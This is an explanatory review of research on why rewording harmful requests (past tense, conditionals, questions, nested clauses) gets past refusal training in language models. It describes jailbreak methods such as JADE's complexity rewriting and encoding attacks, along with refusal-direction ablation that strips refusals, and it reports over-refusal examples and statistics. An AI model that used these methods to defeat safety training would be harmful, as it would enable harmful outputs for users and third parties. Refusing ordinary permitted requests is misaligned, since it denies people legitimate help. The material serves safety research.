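# Why Complex Sentences Get Past Refusal Training: Misread Requests or Shallow Safety Features

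## The question and the terms it needs

Refusal training teaches a chat model to turn down harmful requests. It mostly works on plainly worded requests, but it works less well when someone asks for the same thing in a different kind of sentence. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms and gave these versions, along with the originals, to 16 open-weight models (models whose internal numbers anyone can download). They measured attack success rate "at ten", the share of requests that got a harmful answer in at least one of ten tries. In all 16 models, at least one rewritten form had a higher rate than the commands did. The increase for the worst form ranged from 15 percentage points (Tulu-3 70B) to 71 (Apertus 8B).

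A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Many jailbreaks are elaborate, with invented personas or optimised strings of gibberish. Jailbreaks that only reword the request are puzzling because the harmful content is still there, usually in the same vocabulary, and a human reader would spot it.

There are three possible explanations for why complex sentences get past refusal training. The model may misread the sentence and fail to identify who is to do what to whom, which is called comprehension failure. It may parse the sentence correctly but not recognize that what it describes is harmful. Or it may understand the sentence and recognize the harm but answer anyway, because its refusal depends partly on surface cues such as wording or grammatical form. This is called shallow refusal. The remedy depends on which explanation is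 right, since improving the model's comprehension will not fix shallow refusal.

### From prompt to reply

It helps to break the path from request to answer into four steps.

1. Recover the sentence's structure: what the action is, who performs it, and on what.
2. Register the harm in the request.
3. Decide whether to refuse.
4. Write the answer.

Comprehension failure means the model misreads the sentence's structure, missed harm means it reads the structure correctly but doesn't recognize the harm, and shallow refusal means it recognizes the harm but doesn't refuse. None of these explanations places the failure in writing the answer, but the answer is still useful evidence, because a model that misread the request should answer the wrong request.

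A model that misreads how the words in a request relate will often miss the harm too, because in many requests the harm lies in those relations rather than in the individual words. A weak internal harm signal could therefore mean either that the model misread the request or that it understood the request but failed to recognize the harm. Only a separate check on comprehension can distinguish the two.

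A transformer, the type of network behind these models, need not carry out the steps one at a time in separate places. But there is some reason to treat harm and refusal separately. Zhao, Huang and colleagues, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct internal signals for the two. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress one signal or the other before the model starts its answer, and that different classes of attack land in different regions.

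### Complex sentences and unusual ones

"Complex" and "unusual" are easy to confuse, and the misreading explanation gets much of its appeal from that confusion. Syntactic complexity is how much structure a sentence has. Linguists usually measure it on a dependency tree, a diagram in which every word attaches to another word, its head, except the root, which is normally the main verb.

Take "The cat chased the dog." The root is "chased". "Cat" and "dog" attach to it, and each "the" attaches to its noun. Tree depth is the number of links on the longest path down from the root, here two (from "chased" to "cat" to "the"). The number of embedded clauses is zero. Dependency distance is how many positions apart a word and its head stand, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*, give the usual formula for its average:

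average dependency length = (1/|D|) × Σ |h − d|

where D is the set of links, and h and d are the positions of head and dependent. In the cat sentence the distances are 1, 1, 1 and 2, which makes 5/4, or 1.25. (Wang and colleagues also count a link from the root to an imaginary starting node, which adds one to the depth and shifts the average. The figures here leave it out.)

The last two rows below show the effect of nesting clauses. They come from *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020). The two sentences use the same twelve words and have closely related meanings, but one is easy to read and the other is nearly unreadable. The rows above them change only the mood or voice of the cat sentence.

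| Sentence | Tree depth | Embedded clauses | Average dependency length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cat chased the dog. | 2 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Chase the dog. | 2 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Did the cat chase the dog? | 2 | 0 | 1.60 |
| The dog was chased by the cat. | 2 | 0 | 1.67 |
| The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away. | 5 | 2 | 1.36 |
| The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away. | 6 | 2 | 3.73 |

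The last sentence uses centre-embedding, which places a clause between the subject and verb of another clause. Here, "ran" comes nine positions after "dog". The easier version has the same number of embedded clauses and almost the same depth, so those two measures don't explain why people struggle with the centre-embedded one, but dependency length does. Wang and colleagues also found only weak correlations between several pairs of complexity measures, which is a reason to distrust any study that reports only one.

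Dependency locality theory, from psycholinguistics, explains the struggle in more detail. As Lakretz and colleagues describe it, linking a word to an earlier one gets harder with every new noun or tensed verb introduced between them. In the centre-embedded sentence, the difficulty score is 3 at "bit" (1 for its subject plus 2 for its object), 7 at "chased" and 5 at "ran", so the theory predicts that comprehension breaks down at "chased".

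Language models show a similar but milder effect. Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, compared pairs such as "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting" and "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting". For all six models they tested, the words of the centre-embedded version, the second in this pair, were harder to predict on average. This makes misreading a hypothesis worth testing, although a model could still understand a sentence whose words are harder to predict.

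The middle rows of the table show changes of grammatical form, meaning mood, tense, voice, or the recasting of a request as a noun phrase. Turning the statement into a command, a question or a passive leaves the depth at two, adds no clause, and moves the average by less than half a position. Changing the tense ("The cat chases the dog") affects none of these measures. Structure can also vary while grammatical form stays the same. Kokot and Poelman (2025), in *Type and Complexity Signals in Multilingual Question Representations*, point out that "Who left?" and "Who ate the cake that Alice brought?" carry the same question markers but differ greatly in structure.

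Some syntacticians would say this table understates the complexity of the passive. In the tradition Chomsky began, passives and questions start as plain statements whose parts then move, and each move leaves a hidden link to the old position that a count of visible words misses. *Syntactic Complexity Phenomena Are Better Explained Without Empty Elements Mediating Long‐Distance Dependencies* (da Cunha and Gibson, 2025) reports two experiments in which people rated sentences where such a link would have to span a long phrase. If the link existed and longer links took more effort to process, the ratings should have been much lower. In both experiments, the ratings fitted the account without movement. The sentences had fronted prepositional phrases and were not passives, so the result bears more on the general theory than on this table, but it favours counting only the links between visible words.

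A jailbreak that uses the past tense or passive voice is poor evidence that complexity stops a model from refusing, because these change a sentence's form without adding a clause. Conditionals are harder to interpret, because an "if" clause changes the form and also adds a clause.

### What refusal training teaches

Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers and on comparisons between better and worse ones. Some of those examples pair a harmful request with a refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides each refusal into a stock statement, like "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. The rationale may be generic, or it may name the requested action and its harm.

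Refusal training strengthens whatever features of the prompt predict a refusal in the examples, without giving the model a definition of harm. If the harmful examples also share another property, such as a certain phrasing, a model that relies on the phrasing will do as well in training as one that relies on the harm. The two models will differ only on requests that have one property without the other.

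### Reading activations and changing them

Behaviour alone will not locate the failure, so researchers look inside. A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers for each token. These numbers are its activations. Every layer of the network adds something to the list, in two stages that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write as

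x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attn(x₁, …, xᵢ)
xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the list for token i, Attn (attention) brings in information from that token and earlier ones, and MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. The running total is called the residual stream. Because attention can't use later tokens, the last token of a request is the first place where the model can represent the whole request. Chat software then appends a few formatting tokens before the reply begins, and researchers usually look for the decision to refuse at those tokens.

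A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to test what information they carry. High accuracy can mislead, so a standard check is to train a second probe on shuffled labels and compare the scores. Kokot and Poelman did this with a probe that separates yes/no questions from "who" and "what" questions. In English the best probe scored 97.3%, against 50.0% with shuffled labels, a relative gain of 0.95. In Arabic the scores were 85.7% and 71.4%, a relative gain of only 0.20. A method that only counted word fragments reached 97.4% on the Arabic questions. Even a probe that passes such checks shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

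The other common tool is a direction, a line through activation space along which some property varies. The simplest recipe is the difference of means. Average the activations over n harmful requests, average them over m harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (1/n) Σ x(harmful) − (1/m) Σ x(harmless)

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how this works and how it can go wrong. Suppose the first number measures how harmful a request is and the second measures how much it sounds like a command. Two harmful requests have activations (3, 6) and (5, 4), with mean (4, 5). Two harmless ones have activations (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives r = (3, 4), which has length 5, so the unit direction is r̂ = (0.6, 0.8).

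We score a request by multiplying its activation by r̂ coordinate by coordinate and adding the products. The harmful mean scores 6.4 and the harmless mean 1.4, so the halfway mark is 3.9. A harmful request phrased as a question, at (5, 0), is as harmful as anything in the sample, yet it scores 3.0 and falls on the harmless side. A harmless but very command-like request, at (0, 6), scores 4.8 and falls on the harmful side. These errors occur because the harmful examples also happened to be more command-like, and subtracting the means includes every average difference between the two sets in the direction, whether or not it relates to harm.

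Steering tests how a direction affects a model's behavior. Researchers either add the direction to the activations, x′ = x + αr, with α setting the strength, or remove it (ablation), x′ = x − (x·r̂)r̂, and observe what the model does. In the toy example, adding r to the harmless request at (0, 2) moves it to (3, 6), the position of one of the harmful requests. Ablating (3, 6), which scores 6.6, leaves (−0.96, 0.72), which scores zero. Unlike a probe, steering gives causal evidence, but it needs controls because almost any change to the activations will flip prompts near the boundary. When Klerings and colleagues steered one model with three randomly chosen features, it refused about 18% of the harmful requests it had been answering.

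Those features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent each activation as a combination of a few directions from a very large dictionary and to rebuild the activation from them. Each direction is a feature, and people can often interpret it by looking at the texts that activate it. A feature might respond to commands, for example, or to talk of medicine. This method avoids the main weakness of the difference of means, because nobody has to choose the contrast in advance. The labels call for some caution because language models write most of them. Klerings and colleagues treat the labels as rough summaries and rely on what a feature does under steering.

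### The refusal direction

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues combined the difference of means with steering, and most later work on refusal builds on their findings. They studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference of means at every layer and every formatting token after the instruction. They then tested these candidates on a validation set and kept the one that best switched refusal on and off.

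Ablating that one direction throughout the network made the models answer harmful instructions that they had almost always refused. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused a request for the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation barely changed scores on most general benchmarks, but it consistently lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The one jailbreak studied, a string of optimised gibberish appended to requests, suppressed the same direction in the smallest Qwen model. The parts of the network that normally attend to the instruction attended to the gibberish instead.

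The direction's meaning is less clear than its effect. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it might represent "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. They could hardly separate these possibilities with their method, since the harmful instructions were also the ones the models refused. This is a serious gap for the question of complex sentences, because a weak signal along such a direction might mean that the model failed to detect the harm, or that it detected the harm and complied anyway.

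Later researchers found more than one direction that controls refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging, and found several that control refusal independently of one another. They also found cones, regions of up to five dimensions in which every direction works. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer. These directions were clearly distinct, with typical cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 (1 means identical, 0 unrelated). Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in much the same way, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. So intervening on one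 direction is enough to control refusal, even though the mechanism that normally produces it has many parts. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found that steering had large effects in Llama models and smaller ones in Gemma.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines what information the refusal decision uses. In OLMo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating the refusal direction cut refusals on the test set from 25% to zero but barely changed the model's moral judgements. Refusal responded to a narrow harm signal, while judgement drew on much wider moral content. This is direct evidence that a model can hold moral information that its refusals don't use, though the main causal test covers only one model, and refusal in Llama-3.1 seemed to draw on the wider content. GPT-OSS-20B reasons in writing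 before it answers, and that reasoning could lead it into or out of a refusal. In such models the decision and the writing overlap, so the four-step path is only approximate.

### What each explanation predicts

These tools should give different results depending on which explanation is true. But pushing on the refusal direction alone settles little, because it acts after every point where the path might have broken. A hard enough push should produce a refusal under any of the explanations. Pushing on something earlier, such as the harmfulness direction or a feature for grammatical form, is more informative. Retraining best distinguishes the explanations when researchers run the harm probe again afterwards, to see whether the model has learned to detect harm it used to miss or has only learned to refuse more kinds of sentence.

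A probe trained only on commands may do badly on questions because its training data was too narrow, and the drop in accuracy would look the same as if the model had missed the harm. Different explanations may also apply to different requests. A model could misread a triply nested sentence, yet understand a simple harmful question and fail to refuse it because its safety features are shallow.

| Explanation | Comprehension questions about the reworded request | Harm probe | Steering | Retraining on refusals in varied sentence forms |
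|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model misreads the request | Wrong answers about who does what, on the same requests where refusal lapses | Signal falls along with comprehension | Raising the harm signal brings back refusal, but comprehension answers stay wrong | Little lasting gain unless the model also parses better |
| The model reads the request but misses the harm | Right answers | Signal falls although comprehension holds | Raising the harm signal brings back refusal; raising a grammatical-form feature does not | Refusals improve, and the harm signal on reworded requests grows with them |
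| Refusal is shallow | Right answers | Signal stays about as strong as for the plain request | Raising a grammatical-form feature brings back refusal with no change in the harm signal | Refusals improve sharply while the harm signal stays about the same |

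## The case that the model misreads the request

Zhang, Pan and Yang, at Fudan University, argued forcefully for the misreading explanation in *JADE* (2023). They published a program that rewrites harmful questions into more complex sentences until a model answers them. They concluded that safety-trained models have a "fundamental limitation" in handling unsafe questions of "excessive linguistic complexity". Across three groups of Chinese and English models, 18 in all, the rewritten questions drew unsafe answers more than 70% of the time on average, while the originals seldom did.

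Zhang and colleagues start from Chomsky's claim that children are born with the principles that all human grammars share. A language model starts training without this knowledge, so they infer that it should not reach a human level of grammar. Grammar also allows an unlimited number of structures for the same meaning, and no set of training examples can cover them all. Any harmful question should therefore have some version complex enough to get past the model's refusal training.

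The researchers support this explanation by pointing to how well the questions carried over between models. About 60% of the questions worked on more than three of the eight open Chinese models, which looks like a shared weakness rather than a quirk of one developer's training. The researchers also use this explanation to account for other known failures. Models contradict themselves when someone negates a question, and an irrelevant sentence can make them get a maths problem wrong. Long jailbreak prompts bury the request deep inside a larger parse tree. In each case, the input has more structure than the version the model handles well.

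In its strongest form, this view is that refusal training is not at fault. The model has learned to refuse harmful requests, but it fails to work out what the complex sentence is asking for. The remedy would then be to improve comprehension, and Zhang and colleagues suggest reducing a complex sentence to its core meaning before the model sees it, or building grammatical knowledge into models from the start. But some of their wording is ambiguous. When they write that models "can hardly recognize the invariant evil" across different structures, they could equally be describing a model that parses every structure and misses the harm.

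### How much nesting it takes

This view is right only if language models lose track of who did what to whom as sentences get more complex, and they do. Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) measured this in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* with CenterBench, a set of 360 centre-embedded sentences and 9,720 comprehension questions. The sentences have one to six embedded clauses. Half are plausible, such as "The cat that the mouse evaded pounced". The other half are implausible because each animal is given its neighbour's verbs, as in "The horse that the elephant neighed at trumpeted". A model that tracks structure should do equally well on both kinds, but one that guesses from what animals usually do will do worse on the implausible ones.

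There are six questions about each noun. The two easy ones ask what it did and who acted on it. The two medium ones ask how many entities there are, or follow the structure one link further (what did the one that somebody startled do?). The two hard ones ask what chain of events led to an action and what followed from it.

Madhusudan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, both in their ordinary modes and with written reasoning before the answer (using the separate model R1 for DeepSeek). In the ordinary modes, overall accuracy fell steadily from about 80% at one embedding to between 24% and 52% at six. Plausibility made little difference up to two embeddings. From three on, the models did better on plausible sentences, and at six the average gap was more than nine points.

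The paper's abstract gives a larger figure, a median gap of up to 26.8 points for Claude. That is hard to reconcile with the paper's tables, where Claude's gap averages about 8 points and is large only on the easy questions.

For refusal, though, the easy questions matter most, because they ask who did what to whom. These are the accuracies on them, in percent:

| Model | Sentences | One embedding | Three | Six | Six, with reasoning |
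|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Plausible | 99.2 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 94.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Implausible | 95.4 | 66.9 | 43.0 | 91.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plausible | 97.2 | 81.7 | 54.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Implausible | 98.3 | 54.2 | 32.7 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (R1 for reasoning) | Plausible | 99.6 | 68.4 | 45.6 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (R1 for reasoning) | Implausible | 95.3 | 48.9 | 20.1 | 68.8 |

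Harmful requests mostly resemble the plausible sentences, since they describe people doing familiar things to familiar objects. Claude still answered four in five of the easy questions about such sentences correctly at six embeddings, a depth that almost nobody writes. It may have answered some of them by association rather than by parsing, but it still reached the right meaning.

The harder questions lower the averages for reasons that have little to do with nesting. Accuracy on them was only 41 to 65% at a single embedding, where the expected answer is sometimes "none". Some of the scoring is also debatable. For the sentence "The lawyer that the judge that the mayor appointed questioned prepared his ...", the official count of entities is three. In all four reasoning traces the paper prints for this sentence, the model answered four because it counted the case. Madhusudan and colleagues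 call this overthinking or overconfidence, but four seems a reasonable answer.

Reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost to nesting. Claude's accuracy on the hard questions at six embeddings rose from 18% to 59% for plausible sentences and from 16% to 61% for implausible ones. But Gemini's score on easy questions about plausible sentences dropped from 97% to 80% at one embedding. The traces also show plausibility influencing the answers. In a sentence with seven vehicles, Gemini decided that the bicycle "cycled around" something because that made sense, although the structure required "orbited".

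The human comparison is only a pilot. Twenty-four volunteers answered questions about eight sentences with up to four embeddings, three people to a sentence. On the plausible sentences, they scored 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% as the embeddings increased from one to four. Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that people may switch strategies as sentences get harder. But each score comes from 18 answers about one sentence, so the recovery at level four could easily be due to the sentence they chose.

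The design of transformers doesn't set the limit that CenterBench found. Nested clauses pose the same problem as matching brackets, because each noun opens a dependency and the verbs close them in reverse order. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that attention can in principle handle such nesting up to a bounded depth, given enough resources. Whether a particular trained model does so has to be tested. This weakens the argument from Chomsky, which implies that systems without innate grammar will always have this limit.

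### How far the limits have moved

In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025) asked people and 31 models the same questions about seven kinds of difficult sentence. GPT-5 correctly answered 98% of the questions about sentences with double centre-embedding, such as "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat", while people correctly answered 32%. On sentences where two similar nouns compete for a verb, such as "The banker that the barber praised climbed the mountain", GPT-5 scored 100% and people scored 37%.

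The human participants saw one word every half second, could not look back, and had five seconds to answer, with late answers counted as wrong. Someone with the sentence on paper would do better. The relevant comparison here is between each model's own scores on nested and unnested sentences. Double nesting was no longer an obstacle for GPT-5, which scored 98% on the nested sentences and 95% on unnested versions. Smaller models still did worse with nesting. Llama 3.2 11B scored 62% on the nested sentences and 75% on the unnested versions.

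Sentences with multiple negations were harder. "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored" literally means that any head injury can be ignored, though most people take it to mean the sensible opposite. GPT-5 got 83% of these sentences right and people got 28%. GPT-4o got 32%, worse than guessing on yes/no questions, so it was usually choosing the sensible reading over the literal one. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 also had trouble with garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong first parse. Fairly recent models therefore do misread some sentences, and they could plausibly misread a request built on stacked negations.

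The 98% for double embedding probably overstates GPT-5's ability a little, because the question always concerned the innermost clause, where the two nouns and the verb are close together. In *Sparks of Pure Competence in LLMs*, Hardt (2025) found that GPT-4 did much worse on the next clause out when the prompt contained no examples. It answered 50% of questions about the innermost clause correctly at two embeddings and 20% at four. For the next clause out, it got 17% at two embeddings and almost none beyond that. Five worked examples raised its score on the innermost clause to 100% at two embeddings and 85% at four, and twenty-five raised its score on the next clause out to 99.5% and 84%.

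GPT-4 had the ability to parse these sentences but did not use it by default. A defender of the misreading view can point out that a harmful request does not come with 25 worked examples of how to parse it. However, some of the shortfall was probably due to format, because Hardt accepted only exact matches. GPT-3.5 went from 55% to 100% on singly embedded sentences after seeing five examples, which are unlikely to have taught it relative clauses.

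Prompting also changed the results on subject–verb agreement across nested clauses. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) recounts that the early researchers who found transformers failing at this had not prompted the models. When a later researcher gave a large model a few example sentences, it did better than people on almost all the nested structures.

The closest evidence for newer models comes from *Diagnosing CFG Interpretation in LLMs* (2026), which tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and others on nested commands in an invented grammar. When opaque tokens replaced the meaningful keywords, every model became much worse at keeping the intended structure, and GPT-5-mini suffered a "severe semantic collapse" while still producing well-formed output. Nesting can evidently still confuse strong models when the vocabulary offers no clues to meaning, but a harmful request in ordinary English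 offers many.

### What JADE did not measure

None of this shows that the models in the JADE experiments misread anything. Zhang and colleagues never asked a model what a rewritten question meant. They used other language models to compare the fluency and meaning of the old and new questions, which doesn't test whether the models in the experiments understood them.

JADE's rewrites also made sentences longer and changed some of the words along with the structure, and a few of the printed examples ask for something slightly different from the original. Wording alone can affect refusal. In *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026), substituting words in harmful requests removed between 8 and 20% of the refusals in five Qwen3.5 models, with the smallest effect in the largest model. The share of answers that a separate judge considered harmful rose by less than three percentage points, so new words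 might explain only a little of JADE's success, but they could still have affected some refusals.

The 70% figure also describes only questions that had already succeeded against one model. Zhang and colleagues ran the program against one model in each group, kept the questions that worked, and then tried those on the rest of the group, so the figure does not estimate how often a more complex sentence gets past refusal. The transfer between models is not evidence of a parsing problem in particular, because models that learned refusal from similar examples would share the same weaknesses.

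Zhang and colleagues classed an answer as unsafe if any part of it was unsafe, even when the model added that it did not encourage such behaviour. Such warnings count directly against misreading, at least for the answers that contain them, because a model that adds one has evidently understood enough of the request to recognise its harm. Zhang and colleagues do not say how many answers contained one.

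Real failures of comprehension tend to look different from successful jailbreaks. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined harmful requests in several languages, including some that small models handle poorly. Among models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, refusals made up 70% of the harmless answers in English but only 23 to 61% in the six other languages. Failed answers, which included misunderstandings, deflections about the language and unusable text, rose from 24% to between 38% and 71%. Some of these failures came from trouble writing the language rather than reading it, so the comparison with complex English is loose. But the results suggest that a model that can't follow a request usually fails to help with it, whereas a successful jailbreak gets a competent answer. The same researchers also asked models to summarise the goal of each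 request, a check that would have been very useful in Zhang and colleagues' study.

### Refusal gives way long before parsing does

The largest difficulty for the misreading view is that refusal can fail on sentences simple enough for models to understand. The three CenterBench models answered 97 to nearly 100% of the easy questions about plausible sentences with a single embedding. Refusal can fail even without embedding, as it did when Klerings and colleagues changed the grammatical form of requests to 16 models. No current model would have trouble understanding "Chase the dog" rewritten as a question.

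The small size of some of those 16 models doesn't fully explain their sensitivity to rewording, although small models parse less well than Claude or GPT-5. Even GPT-3.5 could reach 100% on singly embedded sentences, and a plain question or a past tense is easier still. If misreading were the main cause, sensitivity to simple rewording should also have been among the first problems to disappear as models learned to follow much deeper nesting between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. It was still present in 2026, though in open-weight models rather than those with the best parsing results.

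If complexity itself interfered with refusal, one might also expect models to refuse simple sentences more readily than complex ones. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) provides a rough check. It had models rewrite hateful text in milder language, a task they sometimes wrongly refused. In five languages, the texts they refused had nearly the same clause counts and parse depths as the full collection. A few models refused simpler texts slightly more often, as this view predicts. Because the study covers wrongful refusals, it is weaker evidence about cases where models should have refused and didn't.

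The CenterBench and negation results make misreading a quite believable explanation for requests that are hard to parse, such as those with several nested clauses or piled-up negations. Simple rewordings need another explanation, so misreading can't be the general reason why rewording works.

### Could a partial reading be enough to answer but not to refuse?

Defenders of the misreading explanation can reply that comprehension comes in degrees. A model might understand enough of a request to answer it but not enough to see that it should refuse. People under pressure read this way too, often settling for the meaning that the main words suggest.

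Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, found that some models do the same when they have something else to work on. They mixed addition problems into sentences such as "The bartender was blended by the cocktail", then asked yes/no questions about what had happened. In one condition the model could ignore the sums, and in another it had to solve them as well. They measured how far the extra task pushed models towards the plausible reading:

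D = (P − I, with the extra task) − (P − I, without it)

For the 14 people whose data Emura and Sugawara kept, the gap between accuracy on plausible and implausible sentences was 6.4 points with the extra task and 2.5 points on plain sentences, a difference of 3.9 points. The gap was also larger with the extra task for GPT-4o, o3-mini and o4-mini, on four of the six sentence types analysed.

The errors clustered where deleting the small grammatical words leaves a sensible sequence. Without "was" and "by", the cocktail sentence reduces to "bartender blend cocktail", which is what bartenders do. The models seem to have fallen back on the order of the main words and on knowledge of the world.

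This is the mechanism the defender needs, but the effect was modest. Even under load, o3-mini and o4-mini stayed close to 100% accurate. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3 and Gemma-3 did worse on implausible sentences when the text merely contained the sums, and having to solve them had no clear further effect. But a number after nearly every word makes the input far messier than a subordinate clause does. Emura and Sugawara also describe earlier work in which longer sentences lowered accuracy overall without making models rely more on plausibility, so the extra length of JADE's rewrites gives no reason to expect partial reading.

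Suppose a model does read a harmful request this way, from its main words and what they usually add up to. If it arrives at the harmful meaning, the information that lets it write a harmful answer is also available for refusal, so the failure lies somewhere after comprehension. If it arrives at an innocent meaning, it will answer the innocent question, and nobody will count that as a successful jailbreak. A reading based on vocabulary should even favour refusal, since it keeps the alarming words.

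A model can misunderstand a request and still give a useful answer, but only in a narrow range of cases. For example, a cooking assistant might be instructed to decline any dish whose smell would bother the person eating it. Someone asks for a peanut sauce "for the guest that the peanut smell that the host loves disgusts". A model that picks up only "peanut sauce", "guest" and "loves" has enough to write a good recipe, but it has missed that the smell disgusts the guest, which is why it should have declined.

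The partial-reading argument works for some harmful requests, where the reason for refusing lies in a detail that the answer doesn't depend on. For instance, the only sign of danger may be a clause about who will use the information and on whom. But many requests in safety tests name the harmful act and its object outright, and a model can hardly give useful help with an act it has not identified. A useful answer may never prove full understanding, but the answer and the refusal usually need the same facts, which limits how many cases the argument can explain.

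The argument could be tested by adding a second task to requests that a model normally refuses, without changing their wording, and asking the model who does what to whom in each. If it stopped refusing mainly when its answers shifted towards a more innocent reading, the argument would hold for those requests. Emura and Sugawara used only harmless sentences. They cite studies in which overloading a model weakened its safety behaviour, but without comprehension questions, that result fits shallow refusal just as well. An extra task also makes the prompt look less like the ones the model learned to refuse.

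## The case that refusal depends on grammatical form

A model can understand a question without having learned to refuse it. This kind of failure is usually called mismatched generalisation, a term introduced in *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A model learns to read and follow requests from a wide variety of text, but its safety training covers a smaller and more uniform set. When the model can understand an input but hasn't learned to refuse it, Wei et al. write, "the model responds, but without safety considerations".

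Wei and colleagues' main example was a harmful request in a standard text encoding that turns English into strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 had probably learned the encoding during pretraining, so they could follow the request even though it looked nothing like the ones they had learned to refuse. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was on topic, so the model had to understand the request, contrary to the misreading explanation. Wei and colleagues also doubted that making models larger would help, because a more capable model understands more kinds of input and safety training has to cover all of them.

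The gap seen with encoded text also appears in ordinary English, between questions and commands. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) paired as many as 2,000 harmful questions with safe replies, mostly refusals, and rewrote each question as a command. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus the questions, the commands or an equal mix of both. Models whose safety examples were all questions gave more harmful answers to commands than the other models did.

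### The past tense

A year later, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) drew attention to grammar with *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They turned 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, with 20 versions of each. GPT-4o gave a harmful answer to 1% of the direct requests. It gave a harmful answer to at least one past-tense version for 88% of the requests (65% according to a stricter judge). With only one version per request, the rate was 57%. Over 20 versions, the rate was 53% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 27% for Llama 3 8B, which had a system prompt urging it to be safe.

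The method worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suspect that such requests contain more conspicuous words, which are often enough to trigger a refusal in any tense. If so, both vocabulary and grammar affect whether a model refuses.

They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of half the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other half. When refusals made up 2% of the training mix, the success rate fell from 74% to 24%. At 5%, it fell to zero. But the model also refused more harmless requests on similar topics, rising from 3% before fine-tuning to 22% when refusals made up 5% of the mix and 61% when they made up 30%. They concluded that past-tense requests lay outside the refusal data, and that models represent the two tenses too differently for refusal to carry over by itself.

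The experiment turned commands into past-tense questions, which changed both their grammatical mood and their tense. Klerings and colleagues separated the two changes.

### Eight forms of one request

Klerings and colleagues started from the same 100 harmful requests, all phrased as commands, and 100 harmless ones on similarly sensitive subjects. They rewrote the requests as four kinds of question (present, past, future and passive), a statement, a conditional and a noun phrase. An automatic judge counted a response as a success only if the model had complied and the content was harmful. The judge's labels matched the researchers' own on 91.7% of a sample of 120 responses. In nine of the ten mismatches, the judge had labelled an answer as a refusal, so the published success rates are more likely to be too low than too high.

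The conditional was the worst form in all 16 models, and it accounts for the rises of 15 to 71 percentage points. Larger size did not protect models, and in the Gemma-2, Gemma-3 and DeepSeek families the gap was wider in the larger model, much as Wei and colleagues had warned.

Those rises are in the chance of at least one success in ten tries, which can be much higher than the chance per try. If a model answers a particular request 10% of the time, the chance that it answers at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A 1% chance per try grows to nearly 10%.

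Gemma-2 2B's worst-case rise was 60 points at ten tries but only 24 points under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token and so gives one fixed answer. The two figures are compatible. If 24 requests out of 100 succeeded every time and each of the other 76 had a 6% chance per try, about 35 more would succeed at least once in ten tries, for a total of 59. The ten-try figure is more relevant to someone who can keep retrying, while the greedy figure is closer to how the model usually behaves.

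The greedy decoding results for Gemma-2 2B also show how grammatical form affects the model's responses to harmless requests. The last column below is the total number of correct decisions, counting both harmful requests the model did not answer harmfully and harmless requests it answered.

| Form | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests refused (of 100) | Right decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
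| Command | 0 | 25 | 87.5 |
| Statement | 2 | 30 | 84 |
| Question, present | 11 | 16 | 86.5 |
| Question, past | 17 | 17 | 83 |
| Question, future | 12 | 16 | 86 |
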